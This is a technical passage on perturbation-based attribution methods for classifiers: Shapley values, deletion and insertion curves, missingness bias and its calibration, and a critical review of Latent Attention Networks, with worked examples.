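The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The factor in square brackets is the probability that exactly the parts in S come before i when all n parts arrive in random order. In the three-word review, "excellent" adds 3 if it arrives before "superb" and 0 if it arrives after it, so its value is 1.5. The same holds for "superb". "Dull" adds −2 regardless of when it arrives. The values are therefore (1.5, 1.5, −2), which match those of integrated gradients with an empty text as the reference input.

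Computing exact Shapley values for n inputs requires running the classifier on all 2ⁿ selections of them. That is 8 runs for three words, about a million for twenty, and roughly 10⁵⁹ for the 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Programs therefore estimate the values. One way is to sample random orders of the inputs, and 100 orders of the 196 patches take 19,502 runs. Another is KernelSHAP, which fits a linear formula as LIME does, but weights the altered copies of the input so that a fit to all 2ⁿ of them would give the exact Shapley values.

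The table below compares the methods on the three-word review. The second row is calculated assuming that each word occurs independently in half of all reviews, and using the score instead of the odds.

| Method | Runs for n parts | excellent | superb | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion or erasure | n + 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Prediction difference, S marginal samples | Sn + 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| RISE, N masks | N | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
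| LIME, N masks | N | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2 |

A quantity called the Harsanyi dividend shows exactly how redundancy separates the first row from the last. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, define it for a set T as

d(T) = Σ_S (−1)^(|T| − |S|)·v(S)

where S runs over all subsets of T, including T itself and the empty set. The dividend is what a group contributes beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups. It is 3 for "excellent", 3 for "superb" and −2 for "dull". For the two praise words together it is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3, and for every other group it is 0. A single removal takes away all the dividends that involve the word, so "excellent" gets 3 − 3 = 0. Shapley values split each group's dividend equally among its members, so "excellent" gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

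Splitting the credit between the two praise words hides their redundancy. The full review would have the same Shapley values if the score were 1.5a + 1.5b − 2c, where the praise words add up, or 3ab − 2c, where praise counts only if both words are present. Removing "excellent" alone lowers the score by 0 in the original classifier, by 1.5 in the additive one and by 3 in the one that requires both words. An investigator who has Shapley values should therefore also look at single removals, which take only n + 1 more runs.

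H-Sets tries to keep such groups visible in images by using second derivatives to find pixels that interact and assigning a value to each group. However, it takes absolute values and requires a combined group's value to be at least the sum of its parts' values. Two redundant patches violate that requirement, as do the praise words, which are worth 3 each and still 3 together.

### Insertion and deletion curves

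Different methods produce different maps, and *RISE* also proposed a way to rank them. It removes parts cumulatively, in the order given by the map. For a deletion curve, start with the original input, replace the highest-ranked part, then the next one as well, and plot the probability of the predicted class. An insertion curve starts from the reference input and restores the parts in the same order. The score of each curve is the area under it:

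deletion = (1/n) Σₖ p(x with its k highest-ranked parts replaced)

insertion = (1/n) Σₖ p(x′ with the k highest-ranked parts of x restored)

A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The parts deleted or inserted need not cover the whole image. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some researchers stop after 3.6, 30 or 50 percent of the pixels, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

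Removing inputs cumulatively, as in Serrano and Smith's erasure test, can reveal redundancy. Suppose the probability of a positive label is 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which is 0.73 for the full three-word review. Removing "excellent" leaves it at 0.73, but then also removing "superb" lowers it to 0.12.

Insertion and deletion often rank maps differently. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, 0.50 against 0.28 for DeepLIFT, but DeepLIFT had the better deletion score, 0.014 against 0.044. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that this is because insertion starts from a black image, where a map that spreads over a large area restores more helpful context, while sharp maps score better on deletion. It recommends deletion because the altered images stay closer to the original. This argument is reasonable, though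 the paper's own method also does best on deletion.

The later points on a deletion curve come from images that differ greatly from the original. Once half of the pixels are black, the probability may fall because of the missing content or because of the black pixels themselves.

### What to put in place of a removed part

Removing a word from a text is simpler than removing pixels from an image, but it can change the weight of the remaining words. The bag-of-words classifier of Grimm and colleagues divides by the length of the post, so deleting one word from a forty-word post raises the weight of each remaining word from 1/40 to 1/39. Replacing the word's vector with zeros and keeping the length at forty avoids this, but gives the network a vector that matches no real word.

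A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so removed pixels must be replaced with a filler. Black is the most common choice, on the assumption that inputs near zero are neutral. Jain and colleagues found no clear justification for that assumption, particularly when only part of the image is black or when the layers add constants. The network's filters also respond to the edges of a uniform patch. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant of occlusion that uses a patch of random pixel values, which avoids a uniform colour but adds a texture.

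Blurring keeps the colours and avoids hard edges, but it removes too little information. When Jain and colleagues blurred entire photographs, they could still roughly identify the right label by eye. If blurring a region leaves a classifier's score unchanged, the region may be irrelevant, or the blurred copy may still contain the information the classifier uses.

A patch from another image contains realistic content, but pasting it in leaves a visible seam and can introduce evidence for a new class, such as a dog's ear in the middle of a lake. Averaging over several patches reduces the influence of any one of them.

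The most realistic option is to have a second network generate the missing content from the rest of the image, as Chang, Creager and colleagues did in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018). The generated patch should have no seam, and the whole image should resemble the training data. But the result then depends on the generator as well as the classifier. The generator may leave artefacts, and it shares a weakness with conditional sampling because it fills in what usually goes with the surroundings. If it replaces the removed hull with a new one, an unchanged score doesn't show whether the classifier uses the hull.

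No filler for removed inputs is best for every purpose. Someone who suspects that a ship classifier relies on water should replace the water with the concrete of a dry dock, because the relevant test is how the output changes when the ship is out of water. A general-purpose map of input importance is not designed to test a specific change like this, and its fillers can shift predictions systematically.

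### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues called this shift missingness bias. They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size, ViT-S, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, removing patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50. A transformer turns each patch into a separate token and can process any number of tokens, so for ViT-S they left out the tokens of the removed patches.

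When Jain and colleagues blacked out random patches of a flatworm photograph, ResNet-50 labelled it a "crossword puzzle", which scattered black squares do resemble. With half of the patches removed, ResNet-50's labels across all the photographs shifted towards a few such classes, including "maze" and "carton". Its labels also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least conspicuous patches first, which suggests that the loss of the object was not the main cause. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new labels were barely related to the original ones. ViT-S kept its original labels much longer, and when they changed, the new labels were usually related.

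Three other fillers gave similar results: the average colour of the dataset, a random colour per image and a random colour per pixel. Blurring reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. ViT-S also did better than ResNet-50 when both received black patches, and it did better still when it received no tokens for those patches.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by how far the overall shares of the labels move. Let p_c be the share of intact inputs that the classifier assigns to class c, and q_c the share after random removal. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

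bias = D_KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_c q_c ln(q_c / p_c)

If a classifier labels half of the intact scans "healthy" and half "tumor", but labels 90 percent of the masked scans "healthy", the bias is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37. The bias is zero if masking does not change the share of each label. Jain and colleagues reported the loss of entropy, a measure of how evenly the labels are spread. When the m classes are equally common on intact inputs, the two measures are equivalent, because the bias equals ln m minus the entropy of q, the distribution of labels on masked inputs.

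The divergence can miss errors and count correct answers as bias. If masking turned every "tumor" prediction into "healthy" and every "healthy" prediction into "tumor", each class would still get half the predictions and the measured bias would be zero. If the mask covers the whole tumor, "healthy" is a reasonable label for what remains, but it still adds to the measured bias.

### What the bias does to attribution maps

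Jain and colleagues then tested LIME, which relies on masked images throughout. They made LIME maps of the same photographs with eight filler colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed barely more than random maps did, so the patches LIME marked depended largely on the filler colour, which should not matter.

They also removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the label changed. On ResNet-50, its own LIME map did no better than the map for a differently trained ResNet-50, the map for ViT-S or a random order. On ViT-S, its own map clearly did best. The ResNet maps may still be informative, because this test also blacks out patches, and the bias may have hidden real differences between the maps. The disagreement between colours is stronger evidence against them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook,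 describes a related effect in which removing pixels at random can damage a prediction more than removing them in an orderly way, because the random pattern gives the classifier something new to respond to.

An investigator searching for a shortcut might run an experiment like one by Jain and colleagues, who removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the labels for the other objects stayed the same. The ResNet's labels changed more often than the transformer's. An investigator might conclude from this that the ResNet relies on people to recognise surfboards, when it may only be reacting to the black rectangle left in a person's place. But the experiment cannot rule out that the ResNet really relies on people more than the transformer does.

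Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out removed most of the bias and made its LIME maps distinguishable from random ones. But retraining produces a new network, whose maps may not apply to the original.

### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues open with the example of a brain scan that a transformer correctly labels "tumor". When they masked irrelevant areas, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They looked for a remedy that wouldn't change how the network processes images, and suspected that they could undo the distortion at the output.

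Their method, MCal, takes the scores z of a frozen classifier and applies an affine correction, that is, a weighted sum plus a constant:

R(z) = Wz + b

For m classes, W has m² entries and b has m, so a classifier with four classes needs 20 parameters. To fit them, one takes pairs of an intact input x and a masked copy x′ and minimises the average cross-entropy between R(f(x′)) and the label that the classifier gave to x. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. In tests with different amounts of training data, each fit took at most five seconds.

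Because the bias grows with the share of the input that is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share, such as 10 percent, 20 percent and so on. They tested it on medical data of three kinds: images with a vision transformer, exam questions with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and tables of patient data with XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees. They replaced image patches with black, words with a placeholder, and table entries with the average. The submitted version of *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* gives the following divergences, where lower is better:

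| Dataset | Input | Original | Retrained | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | image | 0.118 | 0.00067 | 0.00743 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | image | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.00882 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | image | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.00429 |
| MedQA | text | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.00094 |
| MedMCQA | text | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.00901 |
| PhysioNet | table | 0.117 | 0.00559 | 0.00501 |
| Breast Cancer | table | 0.102 | 0.00568 | 0.00002 |
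| CTG (fetal heart monitoring) | table | 0.106 | 0.00661 | 0.00335 |

MCal had a lower divergence than retraining on seven of the eight datasets, but retraining did about eleven times better on the brain scans. The comparison favours MCal, however, because MCal used a separate correction for each share of missing input, whereas a single retrained network had to handle all of them. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that MCal with a single correction usually did worse than retraining.

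These results also cast doubt on Jain and colleagues' proposal to leave out the tokens of removed patches. When Sridhar and colleagues adapted the vision transformer to ignore masked patches, the divergence rose from 0.118 to 0.140 on brain scans and fell only slightly on the other two image datasets. Using XGBoost's own handling of missing entries more than doubled the divergence on two of the three tables. Part of the difference from the earlier study may be due to the data, since removing the tumour from a brain scan creates evidence for "healthy", whereas removing the flatworm from a photograph does not create evidence for "crossword puzzle".

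### Whether corrected outputs explain the original classifier

Sridhar and colleagues say that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier. They intend the corrected version to replace the original, and it was at least about as accurate at every share of missing input. A map of the corrected classifier explains the predictions people receive if they use that version. If they keep using the original, the map describes a related classifier, and there are several reasons to be cautious about applying it to the original.

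The correction can change labels without changing what the scores depend on. In an illustration by Sridhar and colleagues, the classifier gives a masked scan 70 percent for "healthy" and 30 percent for "tumor", and the correction changes these to 40 and 60. Adding 1.25 to the "tumor" score would be enough to make this change. But if the correction adds the same constant to that score for every version of the scan, the constant cancels out when two versions are compared. The effects of removing inputs on the "tumor" score therefore stay the same, as do its LIME weights and Shapley values.

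The matrix W does change the map, but only by mixing. The effect of a removal on the corrected score of class c is

Σₖ W_ck·(zₖ − zₖ′)

where z and z′ are the original scores before and after. LIME weights and Shapley values combine in the same way, so a corrected map of scores is a weighted sum of the original maps for all the classes. Suppose the corrected "tumor" score is 0.8 times the original "tumor" score minus 0.5 times the "healthy" score. A patch whose removal leaves the "tumor" score alone but raises the "healthy" score by 2 then gets an attribution of 1 for "tumor". This is defensible, since the patch does affect the choice between the two labels, but the original map for "tumor" would have left it blank. With a separate correction for each share of missing input, even this simple relation breaks down, because the constants and weights differ between the versions compared.

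A more serious problem is that MCal is trained to restore the label of the intact input, even for masked copies in which the tumour itself is gone. This rewards outputs that change little under removal, but a removal test is meant to find which removals change the output. In the brain scan experiments, removing the top-ranked patches affected the corrected classifier less than the original. Sridhar and colleagues count this as robustness, but it could also mean that the correction hides some real dependence. With the correction, the top-ranked patches alone also preserved the prediction better, which Sridhar and colleagues take as a sign of better maps. But a classifier that has learned to keep its label under masking would improve on that test with any map.

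Decker, Tresp and Buettner take a more cautious approach in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025). Their method, ReCalX, corrects only the classifier's confidence. It divides all the scores by a temperature, a positive number that depends on how much of the input is missing. This never changes which score is highest, so they can claim in the published version's abstract that ReCalX preserves the original predictions. They report more robust maps and better results in tests with retraining. ReCalX therefore cannot correct the classification of the brain scan, which would remain "healthy" at any temperature.

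Neither correction removes the need to test the original classifier with several different fillers. If black, blurred and realistic replacements of a region all lower the uncorrected score by similar amounts, the filler probably did not cause the drop. If only the black replacement lowers it, the classifier may be responding to the black patch.

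## Latent Attention Networks: learning which inputs can be replaced by noise

A Latent Attention Network is a second neural network that learns how much of each pixel or word can be replaced by noise before a trained classifier's output changes. *Latent Attention Networks* (Grimm, Arumugam and colleagues, 2017), which also circulates as *Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks*, proposed using this replaceability to measure latent attention. With occlusion, RISE and LIME, the investigator or a random-number generator chooses the masks in advance. A Latent Attention Network instead searches for a mask that replaces as much of the input as possible while changing the output as little as possible.

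### The two networks and the loss

The classifier F has finished training, and its weights stay frozen. The mask network A receives the same input x as F and outputs a replacement mask A(x), which has a value between 0 and 1 for each part of the input. Each round of training has four steps:

1. A produces a mask for x.
2. The program draws a noise input η, for instance another image from the training data, and mixes it with x: x̃ = A(x)·η + (1 − A(x))·x.
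3. F processes both x and x̃, and a function L_F measures how far apart the two outputs are.
4. The program adjusts A's weights to lower the total loss.

The total loss for an input x is

L(x) = E[L_F(F(x̃), F(x))] − β·mean(A(x))

E is the average over draws of the noise, and β is a positive number that the investigator chooses. Mixing happens separately for each part of the input. For example, a pixel with brightness 0.8, noise 0.2 and mask value 0.25 becomes 0.25·0.2 + 0.75·0.8 = 0.65.

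The first term penalises masks that change the output, and the second rewards masks that replace more of the input with noise. A low mask value means A kept that part of the input, so the published heatmaps show low values in warm colours. The method therefore tests whether the kept parts are sufficient to preserve the output when noise replaces everything else.

L_F is usually the loss that F was trained with, normally cross-entropy for a classifier. It compares F's output for x̃ with F's output for x, so the method can also explain a wrong label. The later paper *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) uses the correct label instead. It passes masked and unmasked images through a ResNet-18 and compares both predictions with the target class. Grimm and colleagues also suggest choosing a different L_F if F is now used for a slightly different task,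 to check whether F depends on the expected parts of the input for that task.

### What access the method needs

Grimm and colleagues call F a black box because they need to know nothing about its layers. But the software must be able to compute gradients through F. For one draw of noise and an input with d parts, the derivative of the loss with respect to a single mask value is

∂L/∂Aᵢ = (∂L_F/∂x̃ᵢ)·(ηᵢ − xᵢ) − β/d

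Training raises Aᵢ when this derivative is negative and lowers it when it is positive. The term β/d pushes every mask value towards 1 equally. A part stays in the image only if adding noise there increases the output error fast enough to outweigh that push. Computing the first factor requires a backward pass through F, so someone who can only send inputs to a classifier and read its outputs cannot train a mask network this way, but could still use occlusion, RISE or LIME.

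Training A takes 100,000 steps for the digit and newsgroup classifiers and 250,000 for a classifier of small photographs. Afterwards, A produces a mask for any new input in a single pass, without running F, so it needs much less computation per image than prediction difference analysis.

A single-input variant learns a mask for just one input. It needs a new optimisation for every input, but it avoids sharing one mask network across thousands of inputs. A shared network with limited capacity may produce masks that fit a class as a whole better than they fit any individual input. If the two variants disagree about an image, the shared network may be the cause.

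### How β sets the price of a pixel

In the digit experiment, β was 5 and each image had 784 pixels. Keeping one pixel completely therefore adds a penalty of 5/784, or about 0.0064, and keeping a square of 12 by 12 pixels adds 0.92. If the classifier gave all ten digits equal probability without the square, its cross-entropy against a confident original answer would be ln 10, or about 2.30, so keeping the square would be worthwhile.

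Grimm and colleagues note that a low β makes nearly every part of the input look important, while a high β can corrupt the input so heavily that F cannot reproduce its output. Their β values range from 0.0005 to 50 and cannot be compared directly across tasks. The largest was for newsgroup posts, where the mask covers the whole vocabulary and each post contains only a small part of it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a β of 50 would add a penalty of 0.005 for each word kept, so keeping forty words would add only 0.2.

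The choice of β therefore affects which regions the heatmap marks as important. An investigator who wants to know whether a region matters should train masks at several values of β and check whether the region stays in the image as β increases.

### Constant and bootstrapped noise

The choice of noise determines what kind of dependence the mask measures. Grimm and colleagues recommend noise that resembles the inputs F normally receives, and propose two versions. Constant noise uses a default value for every part of the input, such as a word count of zero or a black pixel in a black-and-white image. Bootstrapped noise is a randomly chosen example from the training data. They expected bootstrapped noise to work especially well for photographs, because real photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels.

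Bootstrapped noise is realistic, but mixing it with the input may produce an unrealistic image. A mask of 0.5 everywhere makes x̃ a double exposure of two photographs, and a mask of only 0s and 1s makes it a collage, so missingness bias can still occur. Averaging over many noise images prevents A from relying on one convenient replacement, but every mixture may still look unusual.

### The mask for the three-word review

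The three-word classifier, s = 3(a + b − ab) − 2c, shows what the loss rewards. Take the review that contains "excellent", "superb" and "dull", with a score of 1. Let the noise be zero for every word and let L_F be the squared change in s. If each mask value must be either 0 or 1, the possible losses are:

| Words kept | Score | Squared change | Mean mask | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
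| one praise word and "dull" | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | −β/3 |
| both praise words | 3 | 4 | 1/3 | 4 − β/3 |
| one praise word | 3 | 4 | 2/3 | 4 − 2β/3 |
| "dull" | −2 | 9 | 2/3 | 9 − 2β/3 |
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |

For β below 1.5, the best mask keeps "dull" and one praise word, which is one of the smallest sufficient sets found earlier. Above 1.5, the best mask keeps nothing, because the empty review's score of 0 is close enough to 1 that the penalty for keeping two words outweighs the benefit of a closer score.

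But a Latent Attention Network can output any value between 0 and 1, and this changes the answer. Suppose it removes "dull" and one praise word completely and keeps the other praise word at a strength of k. The score is then 3k and the loss is

(3k − 1)² − β(3 − k)/3

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives k = 1/3 − β/54, for β up to 18. With β = 1, k is about 0.31, the score is 0.94 and the loss is −0.89. The best all-or-nothing mask has a higher loss, −0.33, so training would favour the soft mask.

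The soft mask marks "dull" as fully replaceable, although deleting it from the review would raise the score from 1 to 3. The score barely changes under the mask because the mask also weakens the praise. About a third of an "excellent" scores nearly the same as a full "excellent" with a "dull", but no actual review can contain a third of a word. The mask correctly minimizes the loss, but anyone who read it as a list of the words that matter would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores "dull". Which praise word the mask keeps also matters little, since both choices have the same loss.

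Random noise makes this compensation harder. Suppose the noise comes from other reviews, in which each word appears independently half the time. If the mask replaces "dull", the word is present in some draws and absent in others, and no fixed amount of praise can compensate in both cases. With β = 1, the best soft mask replaces one praise word completely, but the other by only 0.12 and "dull" by 0.13. It keeps almost all of "dull" and one praise word, as the all-or-nothing mask did. In this example, bootstrapped noise gives a much better map than zero noise with the same classifier and no other change to the loss.

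### The grid in the digit masks

For the digit classifier, Grimm and colleagues placed digits of 12 by 12 pixels at random positions in a 28 by 28 image. Their mask network had one hidden layer of 100 units, and they used bootstrapped noise.

The masks showed a blob of importance around each digit, which is easy to understand, and a grid of important pixels across the black background, which looked the same in every image. Grimm and colleagues concluded that the classifier first uses the grid to detect a digit somewhere in the image, then directs attention to that area to determine which digit it is.

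They tested this idea by predicting where the classifier would fail. If it relies on the grid to find digits, it should do worse on digits in places the grid does not cover. They shrank the digits further, to 7 by 7 pixels, to fit them between the grid and the edge of the image, then measured accuracy at each position. Accuracy fell near the edges, where the grid was weakest.

For another test, they built a dataset in which digits never appeared in the bottom right 12 by 12 pixels, and trained both networks again. The grid was now missing from that corner, and the classifier was less accurate on digits placed there.

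These predictions about the classifier's behaviour came true, but the same results would be likely without any detection phase. A network that has never seen a digit in the bottom right corner will probably do badly on one there, with or without a grid. The test at the edges has a similar weakness. A digit 12 pixels wide cannot be centred much closer than six pixels to the edge, so the digits 7 pixels wide near the edges were in positions where no training digit had been centred.

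The choice of noise could also explain the grid, though Grimm and colleagues do not discuss this. Each bootstrapped noise image contains its own digit. If the mask let noise replace the whole background, a second digit would often appear in the image, and the classifier might label that one instead. Background pixels could therefore be important because they must stay black to keep out a second digit. If so, the grid would not show how the classifier finds the original digit.

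This explanation also predicts where the grid should appear. A digit 12 pixels wide can be placed in 17 · 17 = 289 positions. The square around the digit covers a pixel in the middle of the image in 144 of these positions, but a corner pixel in only one. If all positions are equally likely, noise rarely adds anything near the edges, so few pixels there need protection. In the second dataset, no noise image has a digit in the bottom right corner, so the grid should disappear from that corner. Both results therefore fit the explanations based on noise and on detection equally well.

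A sparse grid can also reduce the cross-entropy by more than the penalty it adds. If the original digit and the pasted one raised the scores of their own classes equally, the classifier would give each a probability of about one half, which would add ln 2, or 0.69, to the cross-entropy. Keeping one pixel in sixteen across the whole image adds a penalty of 5/16, or 0.31. The grid would therefore lower the total loss if it broke up the pasted digits enough for the classifier to disregard them. It is less clear why the kept pixels form such a regular pattern, but both convolutional layers move their filters in steps of two pixels, which could make pixels at regular intervals more influential than their neighbours.

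The classifier's design also makes the two-phase account hard to take literally. Each number in its second layer depends on a window of only 10 by 10 pixels. The final layer adds up weighted contributions from all those windows, so no later layer can process an area again after an earlier one has detected a digit there. A second digit far enough from the first would add its own contributions to the scores, as the noise explanation requires.

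Drawing the noise for each image only from other images of the same digit could distinguish between the two explanations. Any digit pasted into an image of a 3 would then be another 3, which supports the right label. The grid should therefore fade if it serves to keep out rival digits, but remain if the classifier needs those pixels to locate the digit.

### Photographs of animals and vehicles

For photographs, Grimm and colleagues used CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels and usually show the object near the centre. The classifier, based on AlexNet, had six convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The mask network had three hidden layers of 500 units and produced one value per pixel, which applied to all three colour channels. The noise was again bootstrapped. (The paper gives β as 5 in one place and 7 in another.)

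The masks for images of the same class shared features, such as tail feathers for birds and hulls or masts for ships. Masks for horses and deer both marked the legs but differed around the head and antlers. Grimm and colleagues inferred that the classifier learns a standard representation of each class and combines parts to tell similar classes apart.

The ship masks bear on the worry that a classifier might recognise ships by the water around them. If the output stays the same when noise replaces the water and the hull and masts remain, then the water is not necessary for the label in those photographs. However, the masks are published only as pictures, without figures for how much the outputs changed. Such a result also would not rule out that the water is sufficient for the label, because the loss is lower when the mask preserves whichever area takes fewer pixels.

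The masks of one class may also be similar because the mask network has to compress the 3,072 numbers of a colour image through layers of 500 units. Objects are usually centred, so a typical outline of a horse would suit many horse photographs fairly well. The standard representation could therefore come partly from the mask network. An investigator could check this by comparing the network's masks with single-input masks for unusual photographs, such as one of a horse lying down.

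Grimm and colleagues used single-input masks for the much larger Inception network and tried several values of β. These masks showed far richer contours than the CIFAR-10 masks, a difference they attributed to the larger images and the thousand classes. But the masks also no longer came from a shared network, and the noise was a random colour for every pixel instead of another photograph. Either change could have affected the level of detail. Random colours also go against their own advice to use realistic noise. A photograph with speckled areas is unlike anything in ImageNet, so some contours may mark places where the speckle disturbs the network.

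### Why zero noise hides absent words

The newsgroup experiment used the bag-of-words classifier described earlier, trained on 11,293 posts and tested on another 7,528. The noise was zero for every word, so replacing a word meant deleting it. For each post, Grimm and colleagues listed the fifteen words with the lowest mask values, which should be the most important.

With zero noise, the mask cannot detect that a classifier depends on a word's absence, even if the dependence is strong. If a word does not occur in the post, its count xᵢ and the noise ηᵢ are both 0. The factor ηᵢ − xᵢ in the derivative is therefore zero, and the mask value has no effect on the output. Only the β/d term remains, and it drives the mask value to 1, which marks the word as fully replaceable.

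In the three-word classifier, the review "excellent, superb" has a score of 3, and adding "dull" would lower it to 1. A mask with zero noise could never reveal this. A real classifier might recognise a post about Apple computers partly because it never mentions Windows, and the mask would not show that either. Grimm and colleagues acknowledged that zero noise does not penalise the mask network for ignoring words from other classes, but they chose it because the masks looked more appealing. This is a weak reason, since a more appealing mask may be less complete.

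Bootstrapped noise would avoid the blind spot by adding words from other posts. The mask would then have to protect the absence of any word whose addition could change the label. The masks would be harder to read, because the list of important words could be full of words the post's author never used.

Most of the words in the published lists are absent from the posts, although by the same reasoning absent words should rank last. For a post about Apple hardware, only five of the fifteen listed words occur in the post. Those five include "mac", "drive" and "computer", while the absent words include "controller", "boot" and "fax". For a post from a Christian discussion group, only four of the fifteen occur. That list omits "god" and "faith", which are in the post, but includes the absent words "jesus" and "church".

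Grimm and colleagues suspected that their mask network lacked the capacity for such a large vocabulary. This is plausible, because a network that cannot produce a separate mask for each post can still lower its loss by keeping words that are common in posts on the same topic. Its word lists would then describe the topic more than the post, so they would be poor evidence about which words determined a particular label.

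Another reason to be cautious about the lists is that both include "UNK", the token for words outside the vocabulary. Grimm and colleagues thought it might matter in the Christian group because biblical names are rare elsewhere, but that doesn't explain why it also appears in the Apple list. The lists also include "this", even though the researchers describe a version of the data without such common words.

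### A test on Pong

In one experiment, Grimm and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, instead of a classifier. They trained it on 3.2 million frames of the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The mask was the same for every frame, so it highlighted the columns where the paddles move and the areas where the ball is often found, but did not follow the paddles or ball.

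They took this to mean that the autoencoder stores the pixels of whole columns and does not track the paddles. To test this, they added a second copy of the player's paddle to some frames. When they placed the copy at an arbitrary position, the autoencoder failed to reproduce it and often produced something like a ball. When the copy was in the same column as the original paddle, the autoencoder reproduced both, although no training frame had two paddles in one column.

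This is stronger evidence than the test with the empty corner because it distinguishes between the explanations. A network that tracked the position of one paddle per column would have had no obvious way to draw two. The evidence also comes from directly changing the input in a way suggested by the mask, then confirming the effect in the reconstructed frames.

### Tanks and clouds

In a well-known story, researchers trained a neural network for the US military to detect camouflaged tanks in forests. The network did well on their own test photographs but no better than chance when other agencies evaluated it. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Grimm and colleagues took the story from a 2008 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky and noted that it may be apocryphal. It is best treated as an illustration of a shortcut, and it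 works as one whether or not the events happened.

Grimm and colleagues recreated the situation with synthetic images. A program placed trees, clouds and tanks at random, but in both the training and test images, clouds appeared only when there was also a tank. A simple convolutional network reached high accuracy on the test images but failed to detect tanks when there were no clouds. The researchers then learned single-input masks with bootstrapped noise and a β of 1. In their example, the mask gave high importance to the cloud and none to the area with the tank.

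This is the method's clearest success on a classifier. The shortcut was known, a test on tanks without clouds confirmed that the network relied on it, and the mask highlighted it. Accuracy on the test images had not revealed this reliance, because those images contained the same shortcut as the training images.

But the mask alone could not have shown that the classifier relied only on clouds. A better classifier might output "tank" if it detected either a cloud or a tank. For an image with both, the mask can preserve that output by keeping just one of them. If the cloud takes fewer pixels to preserve, the mask will mark the cloud and leave the tank blank, as it did for the classifier that failed without clouds. The two classifiers would differ only on images of tanks under clear skies, which the better one would still label "tank".

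The noise also matters here because it comes from the training data, so some noise images contain clouds. Replacing the sky in an image of an empty forest would sometimes paste in a cloud and change the label to "tank", so the mask would have to protect the clear sky. This might puzzle an investigator, but it would correctly indicate that the label depends on the absence of clouds. Zero noise on a black background might have hidden that dependence.

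### Missing comparisons and the claim to be first

Grimm and colleagues do not compare their masks numerically with any other method's, so their experiments don't show whether a Latent Attention Network would find the clouds more reliably than occlusion, a simpler method that would probably have found them too. They could have used deletion curves to compare the methods on the same classifiers. Another useful check would be to train several mask networks on one classifier from different random starting weights. If their masks disagreed, at least some of the differences would come from the mask networks. A mask's shape can also carry information about the class, as *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) showed for a classifier trained on masked digits. Keeping F frozen reduces this risk, because F cannot learn to classify inputs by the mask's shape.

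Grimm and colleagues claimed that, as far as they knew, they were the first to visualise attention in an arbitrary network, and that all earlier network visualisation methods were specific to particular designs. Clark (2017) reported this in June as the researchers' own claim, in *Issue 46* of the newsletter Import AI. The claim is too broad, because LIME, which is a year older, works with any classifier and does not even need gradients. Grimm and colleagues cite LIME, but as a method for explaining decisions rather than for visualising attention.

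Learned masks also predate Latent Attention Networks. In April 2017, Fong and Vedaldi released a method that learns a mask for a single image by gradient descent through a classifier. In May, Dabkowski and Gal released one that trains a second network to produce masks in a single pass, which is very close to the idea of a Latent Attention Network. Both papers dealt with image classifiers, so it is more defensible to say that Grimm and colleagues extended learned masks to text and to an autoencoder. They probably didn't know of the other two papers, which had appeared only weeks before.

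The paper should be cited as a preprint, although the header of its PDF names ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Neither the conference's own list of papers, ICLR (2018), nor the list of 337 papers in ML Anthology's *ICLR 2018* (2018) includes it under either title. The website of co-author David Abel lists the work of Grimm and colleagues as a 2017 preprint, with no conference. There is no sign that its experiments passed peer review at ICLR.

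## Other learned masks, and how a mask can mislead

A Latent Attention Network is one of several methods that use gradients to search for a mask. The methods differ in how they search, what they require of the mask and how they limit its size, and these choices affect which pixels or words the mask marks. With any of these methods, an optimiser that tries hundreds of masks may find one that meets the objective for reasons unrelated to how the classifier processed the original input.

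### Choices in designing a mask

Methods that learn masks can either train a network to predict them or optimise a separate mask for each input, which takes hundreds of passes through the classifier each time. Latent Attention Networks come in both forms.

A method must also aim either to preserve the output or to destroy it. For the full three-word review, with zero as the replacement for every word, a preserving search could minimise the number of words kept minus the score s. Its best result is −2, from keeping a single praise word. A destroying search could minimise the number of words replaced plus the score. Its best result is 0, from replacing both praise words. Only the destroying mask therefore shows that the praise words are redundant. Neither mask marks "dull", because both searches treat a rise in the score as harmless. The Latent Attention Network's loss penalises any change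 in the output, so its best all-or-nothing mask kept "dull".

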